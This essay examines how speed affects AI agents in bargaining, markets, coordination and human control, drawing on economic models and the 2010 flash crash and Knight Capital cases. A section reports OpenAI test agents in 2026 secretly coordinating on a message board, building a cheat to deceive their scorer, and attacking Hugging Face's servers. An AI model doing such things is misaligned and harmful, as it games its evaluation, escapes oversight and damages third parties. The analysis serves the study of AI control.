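Suppose waiting costs the human 0.1 per cent of the deal's value per day, and the human takes a day to make a counter-offer. A machine at s = 50 could differ in its impatience, in its reply time, or in both. If a day costs the machine as much as 50 days cost the human, it loses 5 per cent a day. If it replies 50 times as fast, it makes a counter-offer in 29 minutes.

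| What speed changes | Human's cost of refusing | Machine's cost of refusing | Machine's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Only the machine's impatience | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Only the machine's reply time | 0.1% | 0.002% | 98% |
| Both | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

These shares come from the model, and real bargaining may look quite different. When only the machine's replies are faster, the human ends up with about $19,600 of the million. A human who refused could get about $20 more a day later, just enough to make up for the wait. Many people would refuse anyway, even though the model's logic is sound.

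The model also depends on both sides caring about very small sums. Binmore and colleagues show that if two people divide a dollar into whole cents, and each loses less than 1 per cent from a round of delay, any division can be a stable outcome. The same problem would arise with the million-dollar contract if negotiators rounded to the nearest $1,000, because a day's wait costs the human at most that much. Binmore and colleagues think that people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than costs of delay, in which case the model still gives a single answer.

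A large advantage from fast replies is also easy to lose. If the machine's owner has to approve every counter-offer and takes 12 hours each time, the machine's share falls from 98 per cent to about two thirds. It falls by about as much if the human on the other side uses an AI assistant and replies within an hour.

### Whose time the machine counts

The machine gets half the million or nearly all of it, depending on whether being faster also makes it more impatient. If the machine at s = 50 replies 50 times as fast as the human and is k times as impatient per calendar day, its share is 50 ÷ (50 + k).

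| Machine's impatience per calendar day | Machine's share |
|---|---|
| Same as the human's | 98% |
| 10 times the human's | 83% |
| 50 times the human's | 50% |
| 500 times the human's | 9% |

An emulated mind would presumably inherit human impatience, and at s = 50 a day's wait would feel like seven weeks. Some writers have suggested that minds running a million times as fast as ours would find space travel too slow to bother with. Their critics replied that such a mind could sleep or slow itself down until something happened, and that how much a delay mattered to it would depend on its goals. One critic proposed that a mind's impatience should depend on how long it expects to exist and how far ahead it can foresee. On that view, an AI system that its developer will replace next year has a reason to hurry, but the reason is equally strong at s = 1 and s = 50, because the replacement date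 is fixed in calendar time.

Sandberg gives two reasons why a faster mind might lose more by waiting, even if it never gets bored. Fast change usually brings more uncertainty, which makes distant rewards less valuable. A system that could do more with its time also loses more by sitting idle. This second reason applies only if the machine has nothing else to do while it waits, since a program that works on something else until the reply arrives loses almost nothing.

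When the benefit of a deal is money, there is a strong case for measuring delay in calendar time. Interest accrues by the calendar day, and an AI agent negotiating for a company should use the company's cost of delay, however fast the agent thinks. Rapid economic growth wouldn't change this. In Hanson's economy of emulated minds, where investments might double every month, everybody would lose a lot by waiting. But a human who could buy the same investments would lose as much per day as a machine, so the ratio between their costs of delay would stay the same.

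Discounting by subjective time makes more sense for an emulated person who runs continuously, bargains for herself and must pay rent in a society where everyone else is fast too. Today's AI agents are much more like the company's negotiator. Under the model, they should gain from replying fast, with little to offset the gain.

### Other offers and the risk of losing the deal

People can often walk away, and a good alternative protects them from a faster party. In the model, an outside option changes the outcome only if it is worth more than the party would get by bargaining. If the human could gain $10,000 by dealing with another customer, the human still gets $19,600 from the machine. If the human could gain $300,000 from the other customer, the human gets $300,000 and the machine gets the remaining $700,000.

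A party can also use force instead of making a deal. Powell (1996) extends Rubinstein's model by letting a party try to impose a settlement, as political parties do when they take to the streets. A side that expects 2 per cent from bargaining has little to lose by trying force, so a fast party that could be attacked or switched off may prefer to offer more.

It also matters when a party can leave. In most versions of the model, a party can leave only after hearing the other side's offer, which gives the other side a last chance to save the deal. Binmore and colleagues discuss markets in which people make binding deals quickly by telephone and can hang up as soon as the other side refuses. "This is my final offer" may then be a believable threat, and the model no longer predicts a single outcome. Bargaining between software agents is probably more like these telephone markets than like a bazaar.

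*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes two reasons to settle: dislike of waiting and fear that the talks will break down. The effect of speed on the second reason depends on the source of the danger. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each day that a rival takes the contract. The human, who needs a day to reply, faces a 1 per cent risk after every refusal, while the machine faces only 0.02 per cent. Even a machine that is 50 times as impatient as the human then gets 90 per cent of the million instead of half.

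Suppose instead that each refusal carries a 1 per cent chance that the other side takes offence and leaves for good. A quick counter-offer doesn't reduce this risk. A machine whose only advantage is faster replies would get about 52 per cent, compared with 98 per cent if talks could not break down.

These results all concern two parties. With three, every division can be a stable outcome as long as one round of waiting reduces the deal's value to each party by no more than half, so the model doesn't predict that the fastest of three negotiators will do best.

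### Committing first

Rubinstein's model excludes binding threats. If the machine could bind itself to taking 90 per cent or nothing, a human who knew this could do no better than accept the other 10. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, Binmore and colleagues doubt that people can often make such commitments, because a party whose bluff fails usually prefers to keep talking. But they consider such commitments overwhelmingly important where they are possible.

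A fast party is more likely to commit first. A company could announce that its purchasing software will pay no more than a certain price, and remove its managers' power to override the limit. The announcement works only if the seller hears about it in time and believes it. If the seller has already made an incompatible commitment, neither side gets anything. Binmore and colleagues cite a model by Crawford in which the parties make their demands without knowing the penalty for backing down. Talks can then end in deadlock, and a larger penalty does not necessarily make deadlock less likely.

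Slowness can also serve as a commitment. A manager might send a final offer that expires in eight hours and then board a ten-hour flight without an internet connection. A machine at s = 50 has 400 subjective hours to think about the offer, but it can only accept the offer or let it expire.

### What each side knows

The three cases assume that each side knows how much delay hurts the other. In practice, a human may not be able to tell whether a machine minds waiting, and a machine that does has good reason to hide it.

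Rubinstein studied this problem with a fixed cost for each day of delay instead of a percentage. When both sides know each other's costs, the side that makes the first offer gets everything if its daily cost is lower, but only an amount equal to the other side's daily cost if its own is higher. When the side making the first offer doesn't know whether the other side's cost is high or low, a high-cost party can gain by acting like a low-cost one, so a low-cost party may refuse a reasonable offer to prove that its cost is low. This helps to explain why real negotiations take time, although the basic model predicts immediate agreement. But many outcomes are possible, because the theory does not determine what people should conclude from an unexpected move.

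Research on bargaining by the economist Ian Krajbich starts from the observation that buyers take longer to reject an offer when they would give up more by doing so. A seller can therefore learn something about what a buyer would pay from a slow refusal, which gives buyers a reason to disguise their timing. Software can time a person's hesitation to the millisecond, while its own delays may reveal nothing because it can compute its answer early and choose when to send it.

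### Time to prepare and many talks at once

While a human spends a day on a counter-offer, a machine at s = 50 has 50 subjective days to prepare for the likely replies. The human's pace also limits how fast the talks can go. If each side makes ten offers and spends a day on each, the exchange lasts 20 days. Speeding up one side by a factor of 50 shortens it to 10.2 days.

Rubinstein's model simplifies bargaining by making the parties take strict turns. Perry and Reny, in *A Non-cooperative Bargaining Model with Strategically Timed Offers*, let the parties decide when to make an offer. If both can react almost instantly, the outcome resembles Rubinstein's. If reactions take time, agreement may be delayed, and the possible delay grows without limit as reaction times increase. A person's slow reactions could presumably allow such delays even in talks with a machine.

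A fast party can talk to someone else while it waits. Binmore and colleagues describe two ways of selling one object to two buyers, which show how much this might be worth. Suppose one buyer values a painting at $120,000 and the other at $100,000, and the seller has no use for it.

- If the seller telephones one buyer at a time and can change buyers only when it is the seller's turn to make an offer, the price is about $60,000. The second buyer might as well not exist.
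- If both buyers hear each of the seller's offers and reply with competing bids, the price is about $100,000, because the buyer who values the painting less would pay anything up to that.

Delays between rounds are short in both cases, so the extra $40,000 comes from making the buyers compete directly. A machine that handles dozens of conversations at once can do this easily, even when the buyers prefer to talk privately. But a slow human can get much of the same benefit by inviting the buyers to a public auction.

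### What experiments have found

People in laboratories do not bargain quite as the model predicts, although more patient participants do tend to get more. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave the two sides unequal costs of delay, and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. Participants adjusted their opening offers from the agreement they had reached in the previous round. The analysis could explain the size of these adjustments only by allowing for a tendency to refuse unfair offers. Someone offered 2 per cent of a million dollars might well refuse, so a machine that understood people would offer more.

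Several studies have let language models negotiate with one another. According to a review of earlier work by the Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, these studies found that the models can collude, and that persuasion and personality affect the results. Bansal and colleagues themselves built a simulated market in which AI agents bought and sold on behalf of imaginary customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers looked for particular meals or building services among 300 businesses. The buying agents could search, send messages, receive proposals and pay. Each tried to maximise the customer's gain, which was

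value of a suitable order − price paid

The value was set at twice the usual price, and an order that lacked any required item or feature was worth nothing.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result. But all of them were strongly biased towards the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The bias may also explain why a longer list of businesses made the results worse. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents that contact more unsuitable businesses get more poor offers early on, and then accept one of them.

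This advantage differs from the one in Rubinstein's model. The formula for the customers' gain does not include time, so they lost nothing by waiting, and the agents made a mistake. Because of that mistake, a seller would benefit from being even slightly faster. In Rubinstein's model, a party that replies 1 per cent faster than an equally patient opponent gets 50.3 per cent of the gain, but in a market where buyers take the first acceptable offer, a seller that replies 1 per cent faster than its rivals gets the whole sale.

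The models in the experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and better ones might not make this mistake. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how AI booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, still checks that a model isn't simply taking the first proposal before drawing conclusions about its preferences. Developers could remove most of the advantage of being first by having agents collect proposals for a fixed period and then consider them in random order.

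### Trading races and batch auctions

Financial markets have rewarded the fastest party for years. Delays in automated trading fell from about a second around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010. Sandberg cites claims that a lead of one millisecond was worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Automated trading has benefited everyone in some ways, by making it easier to buy and sell and making prices more informative. Other gains come at a competitor's expense, as when a trader reaches the front of a queue ahead of others with the same information and strategy.

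Racing to act first also discourages people from checking information. In 2013, the Israeli military posted a message on Twitter about the Yom Kippur War, fought 40 years earlier, and oil prices jumped. A trader who had stopped to verify the news would have been too late, so once prices were moving, it no longer made sense to act only on news that was true.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim compared the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, traded in Chicago, with that of a fund tracking the same index, traded in New York. The two prices move together over minutes but often diverge over a few milliseconds, which lets a fast trader buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. A typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition had made traders faster, but the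 profit from each opportunity had hardly changed.

Budish and colleagues blame the rule that exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share for $100.00, and public news makes it worth $100.10. The dealer tries to withdraw the offer while nine other firms try to accept it. If all ten see the news at the same moment and are equally fast, the dealer loses the race nine times out of ten. Dealers protect themselves by charging all their customers slightly more.

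The proposed remedy is a *frequent batch auction*. The exchange collects orders for a short period, such as 100 milliseconds, and then processes them together at a single price. The nine firms now have to outbid one another for the dealer's share, which pushes the price up to about $100.10 and leaves them with no profit. A one-millisecond lead helps only if the news arrives so late in the period that fast firms can still respond and slow ones can't. With a 100-millisecond period, that happens about 1 per cent of the time.

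A tenth of a second is still far too short for a human trader, but a similar rule with a longer interval could work for other negotiations. If a human and a machine exchange offers only on Friday afternoons, each must wait a week to make a counter-offer. A machine that is no more impatient than the human then gets half the gain instead of 98 per cent.

The rule has to bind both sides. If the human replied only on Fridays while the machine still answered within 29 minutes, the model would give the machine 99.7 per cent. Even when the rule applies to both, the machine has 50 subjective weeks to work on its next offer, while the human has one.

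## Whether fast agents coordinate better than people do

A machine can win a negotiation with a person by replying first. Machines that share a goal aren't competing with one another, but they still have to share what they know, divide up the work and settle disagreements. Human organisations spend much of their time on these tasks. If fast agents could coordinate better than people, a large group of them would be more powerful than one would expect from the speed of its members.

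### Which parts speed up

Suppose ten engineers spend one hour of every eight-hour day in a meeting. If all ten ran at s = 50, the meeting would take 72 seconds. It would still take up an eighth of their subjective working time, so coordination would use the same share of the group's effort. But the group would save calendar time, because a hundred such meetings in a row would take two hours instead of a hundred.

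Speed doesn't solve the problem of too many messages, either. In a group of 1,200 where everyone posts one message an hour and reads all the others, a new message arrives every three seconds. A member at s = 50 has 150 subjective seconds for each message, which is enough time to read it. But fast members also have more to report, and if they post 50 times as often, each again has only three subjective seconds per message.

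Fast agents can't settle some disagreements any sooner than people can, because the disagreements are about facts. If two agents disagree about which of two alloys is stronger, they have to wait for somebody to test both.

### What copies can skip

Agents that are copies of one another can coordinate with less talking. A three-hour briefing for a hundred engineers takes 300 working hours, but a company can brief one AI agent and then copy it a hundred times with the briefing in its memory. Copies with the same training also tend to read an instruction the same way, so they should need less explanation from one another. They can leave notes in a shared file for others to read when needed, so they don't have to schedule meetings. A fast coordinator can keep track of many workers, like the boss in Hanson's firm.

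The copies' memories diverge as soon as they start different jobs, and from then on they have to exchange messages as people do. If they are fast enough, distance can delay those messages too much. Sandberg notes that signals already travel at close to the speed of light, so faster computers will not shorten the trip by much. A round trip between London and New York through optical fibre takes about 53 milliseconds, which is nearly 15 subjective hours at a million times human speed. A group in London could hold a full day of discussions before hearing from New York, and the two groups could easily make incompatible decisions.

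Today's models are far from that point. At 65 tokens per second, a model writes three or four tokens during the round trip. A more ordinary delay occurs when an agent doesn't see a message until it finishes what it is doing and checks.

Copies also share mistakes. Suppose five people review a design, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a certain flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 designs. If the reviewers are five copies with the same blind spot, all five miss it once in five designs.

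### Experiments with teams of agents

Researchers have mostly compared teams of AI agents with a single agent or a smaller team, not with people. The results show when coordination is worth the overhead for agents, but not whether a human team would have done better.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with teams of agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. The teams had one of four structures. In the simplest, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the others, the agents reported to a coordinator, talked directly to one another, or did both. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent.

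| Task | Worst team structure, compared with one agent | Best team structure |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could read the regulatory news while a second went through the company's filings and a third looked at its operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, making an object takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, and used much of its budget on messages about a job that needed only one agent.

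Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, since there was less left to gain. But the budgets were equal, so this comparison tested efficiency. A company in a hurry might accept a slightly worse result at several times the cost if a team delivered it sooner, and the success rates in the table don't measure speed.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied the number of copies of one model that answered algebra questions together. Two copies got 61 per cent right, four got 73 per cent, and eight got 65 per cent. The decline appeared even when the researchers held the amount of text fixed, so they attribute it to coordination rather than the difficulty of reading a long discussion. The percentages would fit a test of 51 questions, in which case the fall from four copies to eight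 would be four questions.

The decline was much steeper in *CooperBench* (2026), where several agents worked on the same program. On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four. Two agents also did worse than one agent doing the work of both.

*Silo-Bench* (2026) tested groups of up to 100 agents and gave each agent only part of the information needed. Every model did worse as the group grew. The agents collected the missing pieces from one another but often failed to combine them into an answer. They also communicated more sparsely in the larger groups, which needed communication most.

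A bigger group can still get more done. When *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled a group from 10 to 20 agents, most models completed more tasks, but requests and finished work piled up. The study's measure of efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4 to 46.8 per cent for o3-mini.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that teams did better at handovers, where one agent starts a job and another can finish it a little later, than at jobs where they had to act at the same moment. Most models still achieved only about 6 per cent of the possible score overall.

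Clearer instructions may not be enough to fix these problems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a study by Cemri and colleagues of seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. They found 14 types of failure, including unclear roles, conflicting assumptions and an agent ending the job too early, and better prompts alone did not fix them. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) adds that agents in large groups often duplicate one another's output.

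### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The largest known case of AI agents coordinating was unintended. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit known security flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for others in shared software. Late on 8 July, one agent started what became the main message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

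These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators had the contents of the board and records of about 1,300 runs, including the agents' reasoning. This was far too much to read in their six days at OpenAI, so AI systems did most of the reading. METR warns that these systems were often unreliable and may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

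Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. The agents given those targets shared an interest in fooling the program that scored their answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that within four hours they had a cheat that worked for every task.

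They then jointly concluded from a research paper about the test that the scorer would read the record of each run and reject any answer obtained by cheating. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have just submitted their answers. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive the scorer. An agent normally stopped running once it submitted, so it could not easily tell the others what had happened.

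Information spread quickly on the board. In its first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. When one agent tried a risky experiment on its own machine and never reported back, within about ten minutes others were warning everyone not to repeat it.

But the messages soon became a burden. By the evening of 9 July, a list of everything at the top level of the board came to 14 megabytes, equivalent to two million words. One agent set up a separate mailbox for its own messages, but no agent used it. Another had the same idea about five hours later, and the first clear case METR found of an agent copying it came about eight hours after that. Although all the agents could read the same board, this simple improvement took some 13 hours to start spreading.

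One agent with a large budget became the main organiser. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts on. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that began with this organiser. The organiser also had other agents find those that were about to run out of budget and recruit them for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own chances. Many agreed, and some wrote in their reasoning that the result would help the other agents.

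To avoid damaging one another's work, agents named owners for shared files and let others veto a plan or ask for a delay. This sometimes worked well. When an important file disappeared and its owner did not answer, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and put up a backup. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, received no vetoes and went ahead. Claude Opus 5 averaged 21 seconds per turn in Artificial Analysis' tests of long projects. At that pace, 40 seconds is about two turns, and an agent waiting for a long command to finish would have missed the chance to object.

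The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. Most agents that joined were trying to find out how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, a second confirmed it, and hundreds stopped their other work to join. Of the 533 agents already established on the board, more than 90 per cent took part. Several coordinators divided the work into "lanes", as the agents called them. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

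METR believes the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. But METR saw no sign that the agents found a general way to fool the scorer during the period it studied. It also could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

### How long people took to find out

The agents had used an earlier message board for weeks before the attack, and some people at OpenAI knew about it. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

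| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents in the shared software, and others begin finding such notes the next day |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, and they decide that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the software, and OpenAI takes it offline |
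| 7 July | Tests resume with a fresh copy of the software |
| 8 July | Agents start a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which shuts them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | Another security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |

OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents nine days after it started and almost eight weeks after a staff member first saw a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not grasp the board's significance in early July.

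The people involved also coordinated poorly, because different staff had seen different parts of what was happening and the information did not reach anyone who could put it together. On the agents' board, a discovery could within hours change what hundreds of agents were doing. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison with people, and it favours the agents. The comparison is uneven, though, because the agents were looking for anything that would help with a single goal, while OpenAI's staff had many other alerts and projects to deal with.

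### Speed, numbers or shared training

The agents do not seem to have needed extraordinary speed to coordinate. If all 53 early participants had taken part from the start, each would have posted about once every eight minutes in the first three hours, a rate that people in a busy group chat can match. Speed probably helped more with the work between messages, such as writing and testing code, though METR did not estimate how fast the agents worked compared with human hackers. The agents could also work without rest, and the attack began in the early hours of a Saturday.

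The number of agents probably explains more. If one agent in 10,000 finds a way to send messages, a test with 20,000 agents has an 86 per cent chance of including at least one that does. Once one agent had found something useful, all the others could use it, and when an experiment failed, the group lost one member out of hundreds. In *CooperBench*, by contrast, every part of the program had to fit the others, so each extra agent was another source of conflict. This may be why small teams did badly in the experiments while a much larger group achieved so much on the board. The models also differed, since those that Kim and colleagues tested all date from 2025 or earlier.

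Shared training could explain why so many agents cooperated. About 95 per cent of those in the attack were copies of one internal research model. They often understood cryptic messages at once, perhaps because they were similar systems working on similar tasks. METR also did not notice agents trying to profit from the others' work without contributing, a common problem in human groups.

They may have learned this behaviour, however. OpenAI says the research model was trained while an unintended message board was available to it. One researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not allow it to investigate that. Copies trained differently might have ignored the board or competed with one another. The agents also did not all need to be exact copies, because the other 5 per cent ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a different OpenAI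 model.

OpenAI concludes that defenders should no longer count on attackers being limited by human attention and coordination. That seems prudent for attacks that consist largely of searching for weaknesses, where one success is enough. There is much less evidence that fast agents would have the same advantage in building something whose parts must all work together. To separate the effects of message speed and model similarity, researchers could give the same tasks to equally large groups of identical and mixed models, and delay messages in some groups.

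## Whether a slower party can control a faster one

OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. Decades before such agents existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might be too slow to control their own machines. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His warning applied even to machines that were neither hostile nor cleverer than people.

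### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, accepted that people may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does. He worried that they would understand it only long after the machine had finished, too late for their criticism to change anything. He thought "the very slowness of our human actions" might prevent people from controlling machines, just as a driver may react too slowly to stop a car before it hits a wall.

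Wiener also argued that control requires timely information as well as the power to act. People with the nerve disorder ataxia may have healthy muscles, but they can't stand up if they can't sense their body's position. Similarly, people may have a working switch but learn too late that they should use it. In another of his examples, a factory makes as many bottles as it can, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a process too fast to interrupt had better be sure that it has the right purpose.

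One of Norbert Wiener's examples of a machine escaping its maker's control was Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM, which could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of training and play. Samuel replied in September 1960 in Science, the journal that had published Wiener's article. In an abridged version of the reply in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's rules. Samuel's *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

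Samuel's reply addresses whether a machine can want something its programmer did not. It barely answers Wiener's point about timing, because a machine that follows its instructions perfectly can still carry out a bad one before anyone notices. Samuel did allow for "an infrequent case of malfunctioning", but faults that are rare per action can happen often when a machine acts quickly. A machine that fails once in a million actions fails about every 12 days if it acts once a second, and about every 17 minutes if it acts a thousand times a second.

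In comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) said that computers had a million-fold speed advantage over the brain, yet he called Wiener's later fears largely unjustified. He complained that people who followed Wiener were blaming the computer for human failings. The two men were closer on this point than they sounded, since Wiener's factory owner also suffers from his own mistake, but they disagreed about whether people would have time to correct such mistakes.

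### How late a correction can be

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping processes on course, can say how much time there is in a simple case. The tank in Sandberg's discussion of late corrections stayed one degree too warm until somebody changed its temperature. Suppose instead that the tank contains a chemical reaction that speeds up as it warms and slows down as it cools. Any error in the temperature, in either direction, now grows by itself. A controller heats or cools the tank in proportion to the error, but each correction arrives after a delay d:

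rate of change of the error = a × (error now) − k × (error d minutes ago)

Here a is the rate at which the error grows if nobody intervenes, and k is the strength of the correction. Some value of k will bring the error back to zero only if

a × d < 1

An error that doubles every 10 minutes has a growth rate of 0.693 ÷ 10 = 0.0693 per minute, so the delay has to be shorter than 1 ÷ 0.0693 = 14.4 minutes. In that time an uncorrected error grows about 2.7-fold. The delay runs from a change in the tank to the effect of the response, so it includes the time spent taking the reading, passing it on, deciding what to do, and doing it.

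Even below the limit, delay makes control harder because the correction must be neither too weak nor too strong. The table gives the range of correction strengths that work when the error doubles every 10 minutes. Strength is the correction per minute as a share of the last known error.

| Delay | Correction must be stronger than | Correction must be weaker than |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 minutes | 6.9% | 104% |
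| 7.2 minutes | 6.9% | 18% |
| 13 minutes | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| 14.4 minutes or more | No strength works | No strength works |

The error keeps growing if the correction is too weak, while a correction that is too strong continues after the error is gone and creates a larger error in the opposite direction. With a delay of 13 minutes, the controller has to judge the strength almost perfectly, which would be difficult for someone seeing the problem for the first time.

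When a process runs faster, its supervisor has proportionally less time to respond. Suppose an error spreads through the work of a group of human-speed minds and doubles every ten hours. Their supervisor has 14.4 hours to respond. If the same minds run at s = 50 and nothing else holds the error back, the error doubles every 12 minutes, and an equally capable supervisor has about 17 minutes.

The condition applies only to proportional correction of an error that keeps growing at the same rate. A controller that also responds to how fast the error is changing can tolerate up to twice the delay. One with an accurate model of the process can in principle tolerate an even longer delay by predicting the error at the time the correction arrives, but in practice its predictions get worse as the delay gets longer.

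The model also omits the option of shutting the process down. A shutdown does not require people to judge precisely how strong a correction to make. It works after any delay, provided that the switch still works and people can live with the harm done by then. If harm doubles every 10 minutes, waiting an hour multiplies it by 64. The model also puts no limit on the size of a correction, although a real cooling system can remove only so much heat. An opponent, unlike a chemical reaction, would also look for ways around its controller.

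### The crash of 6 May 2010

Fifty years to the day after Science published Wiener's article, the main fall in American share prices and the start of their recovery took only a quarter of an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9 per cent below its opening level. Prices had been unstable all day because of bad economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. Then a mutual fund used a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth more than $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates them.

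The timeline below combines the accounts in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, Mother Jones (2010) and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which all draw on the findings of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling, and fast automated traders buy many of the contracts |
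| About 2:41 | The fast traders start selling aggressively as well |
| About 2:44 | With few other buyers left, they pass contracts back and forth among themselves |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices steady |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling, after six minutes in a rising market |

The program sold 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, points out that this created a loop, since the program's sales raised the volume and higher volume made it sell faster. The loop could sustain itself without other customers if each contract changed hands more than about 11 times within a minute, because 9 per cent of 11.1 is 1, so each contract sold would lead the program to sell at least one more. Fast traders can raise volume this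 way by passing contracts back and forth, even if no one new wants to buy.

The fund's selling cannot have been the only cause of the fall. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of its order, and prices rose while it sold the rest. Chilton also found no single culprit. Years later, American authorities accused a London trader of contributing to the crash with sell orders he never meant to carry out.

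The evidence on what ended the fall is a little clearer. In slides presented that May, SEC and CFTC staff dated the start of the rebound to the pause (SEC, 2010). CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says that the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and we can't tell from a single crash what would have happened without the pause. But the timing is consistent with the pause having ended the fall, and the regulators' report also describes selling pressure easing and buyers returning during those five seconds.

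Five seconds is too short for a person to work out why a market is falling, so the pause probably helped by breaking the loop. Nobody had to diagnose the problem, because the exchange had decided beforehand what kind of price movement would trigger a stop. The recovery was incomplete at first. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting near the market price than before.

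For more than five minutes from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes for 1,665 securities were 5 to 20 seconds late or worse, while its private feeds were on average 0.008 seconds late, according to ForexLive (2010). A trader with only the public quotes therefore saw prices with at least 600 times the delay of one with a private feed, regardless of how fast either could think.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

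On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to an SEC order issued the following year, Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened, customers' orders activated an old program on that server, which kept sending orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. In trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent more than four million orders and traded 397 million shares.

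This was the kind of machine Samuel had described, with no will and nothing in it that people had not put there, yet it did what Wiener feared. Knight lost an average of $10 million a minute, so a team that needed ten minutes to understand the problem would have lost about $100 million in that time. When harm accumulates steadily, its total is the rate multiplied by the delay. That total can be ruinous even if the loss does not double every few minutes, so the condition a × d < 1 cannot be used to predict whether the firm survives.

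Knight's staff acted during the 45 minutes, but one of their corrections made things worse. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running the old program too. A faster response would have helped only if it had been the right one, and Knight had no procedure for disconnecting from the market while staff looked for the fault.

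### Code that outruns its reviewers

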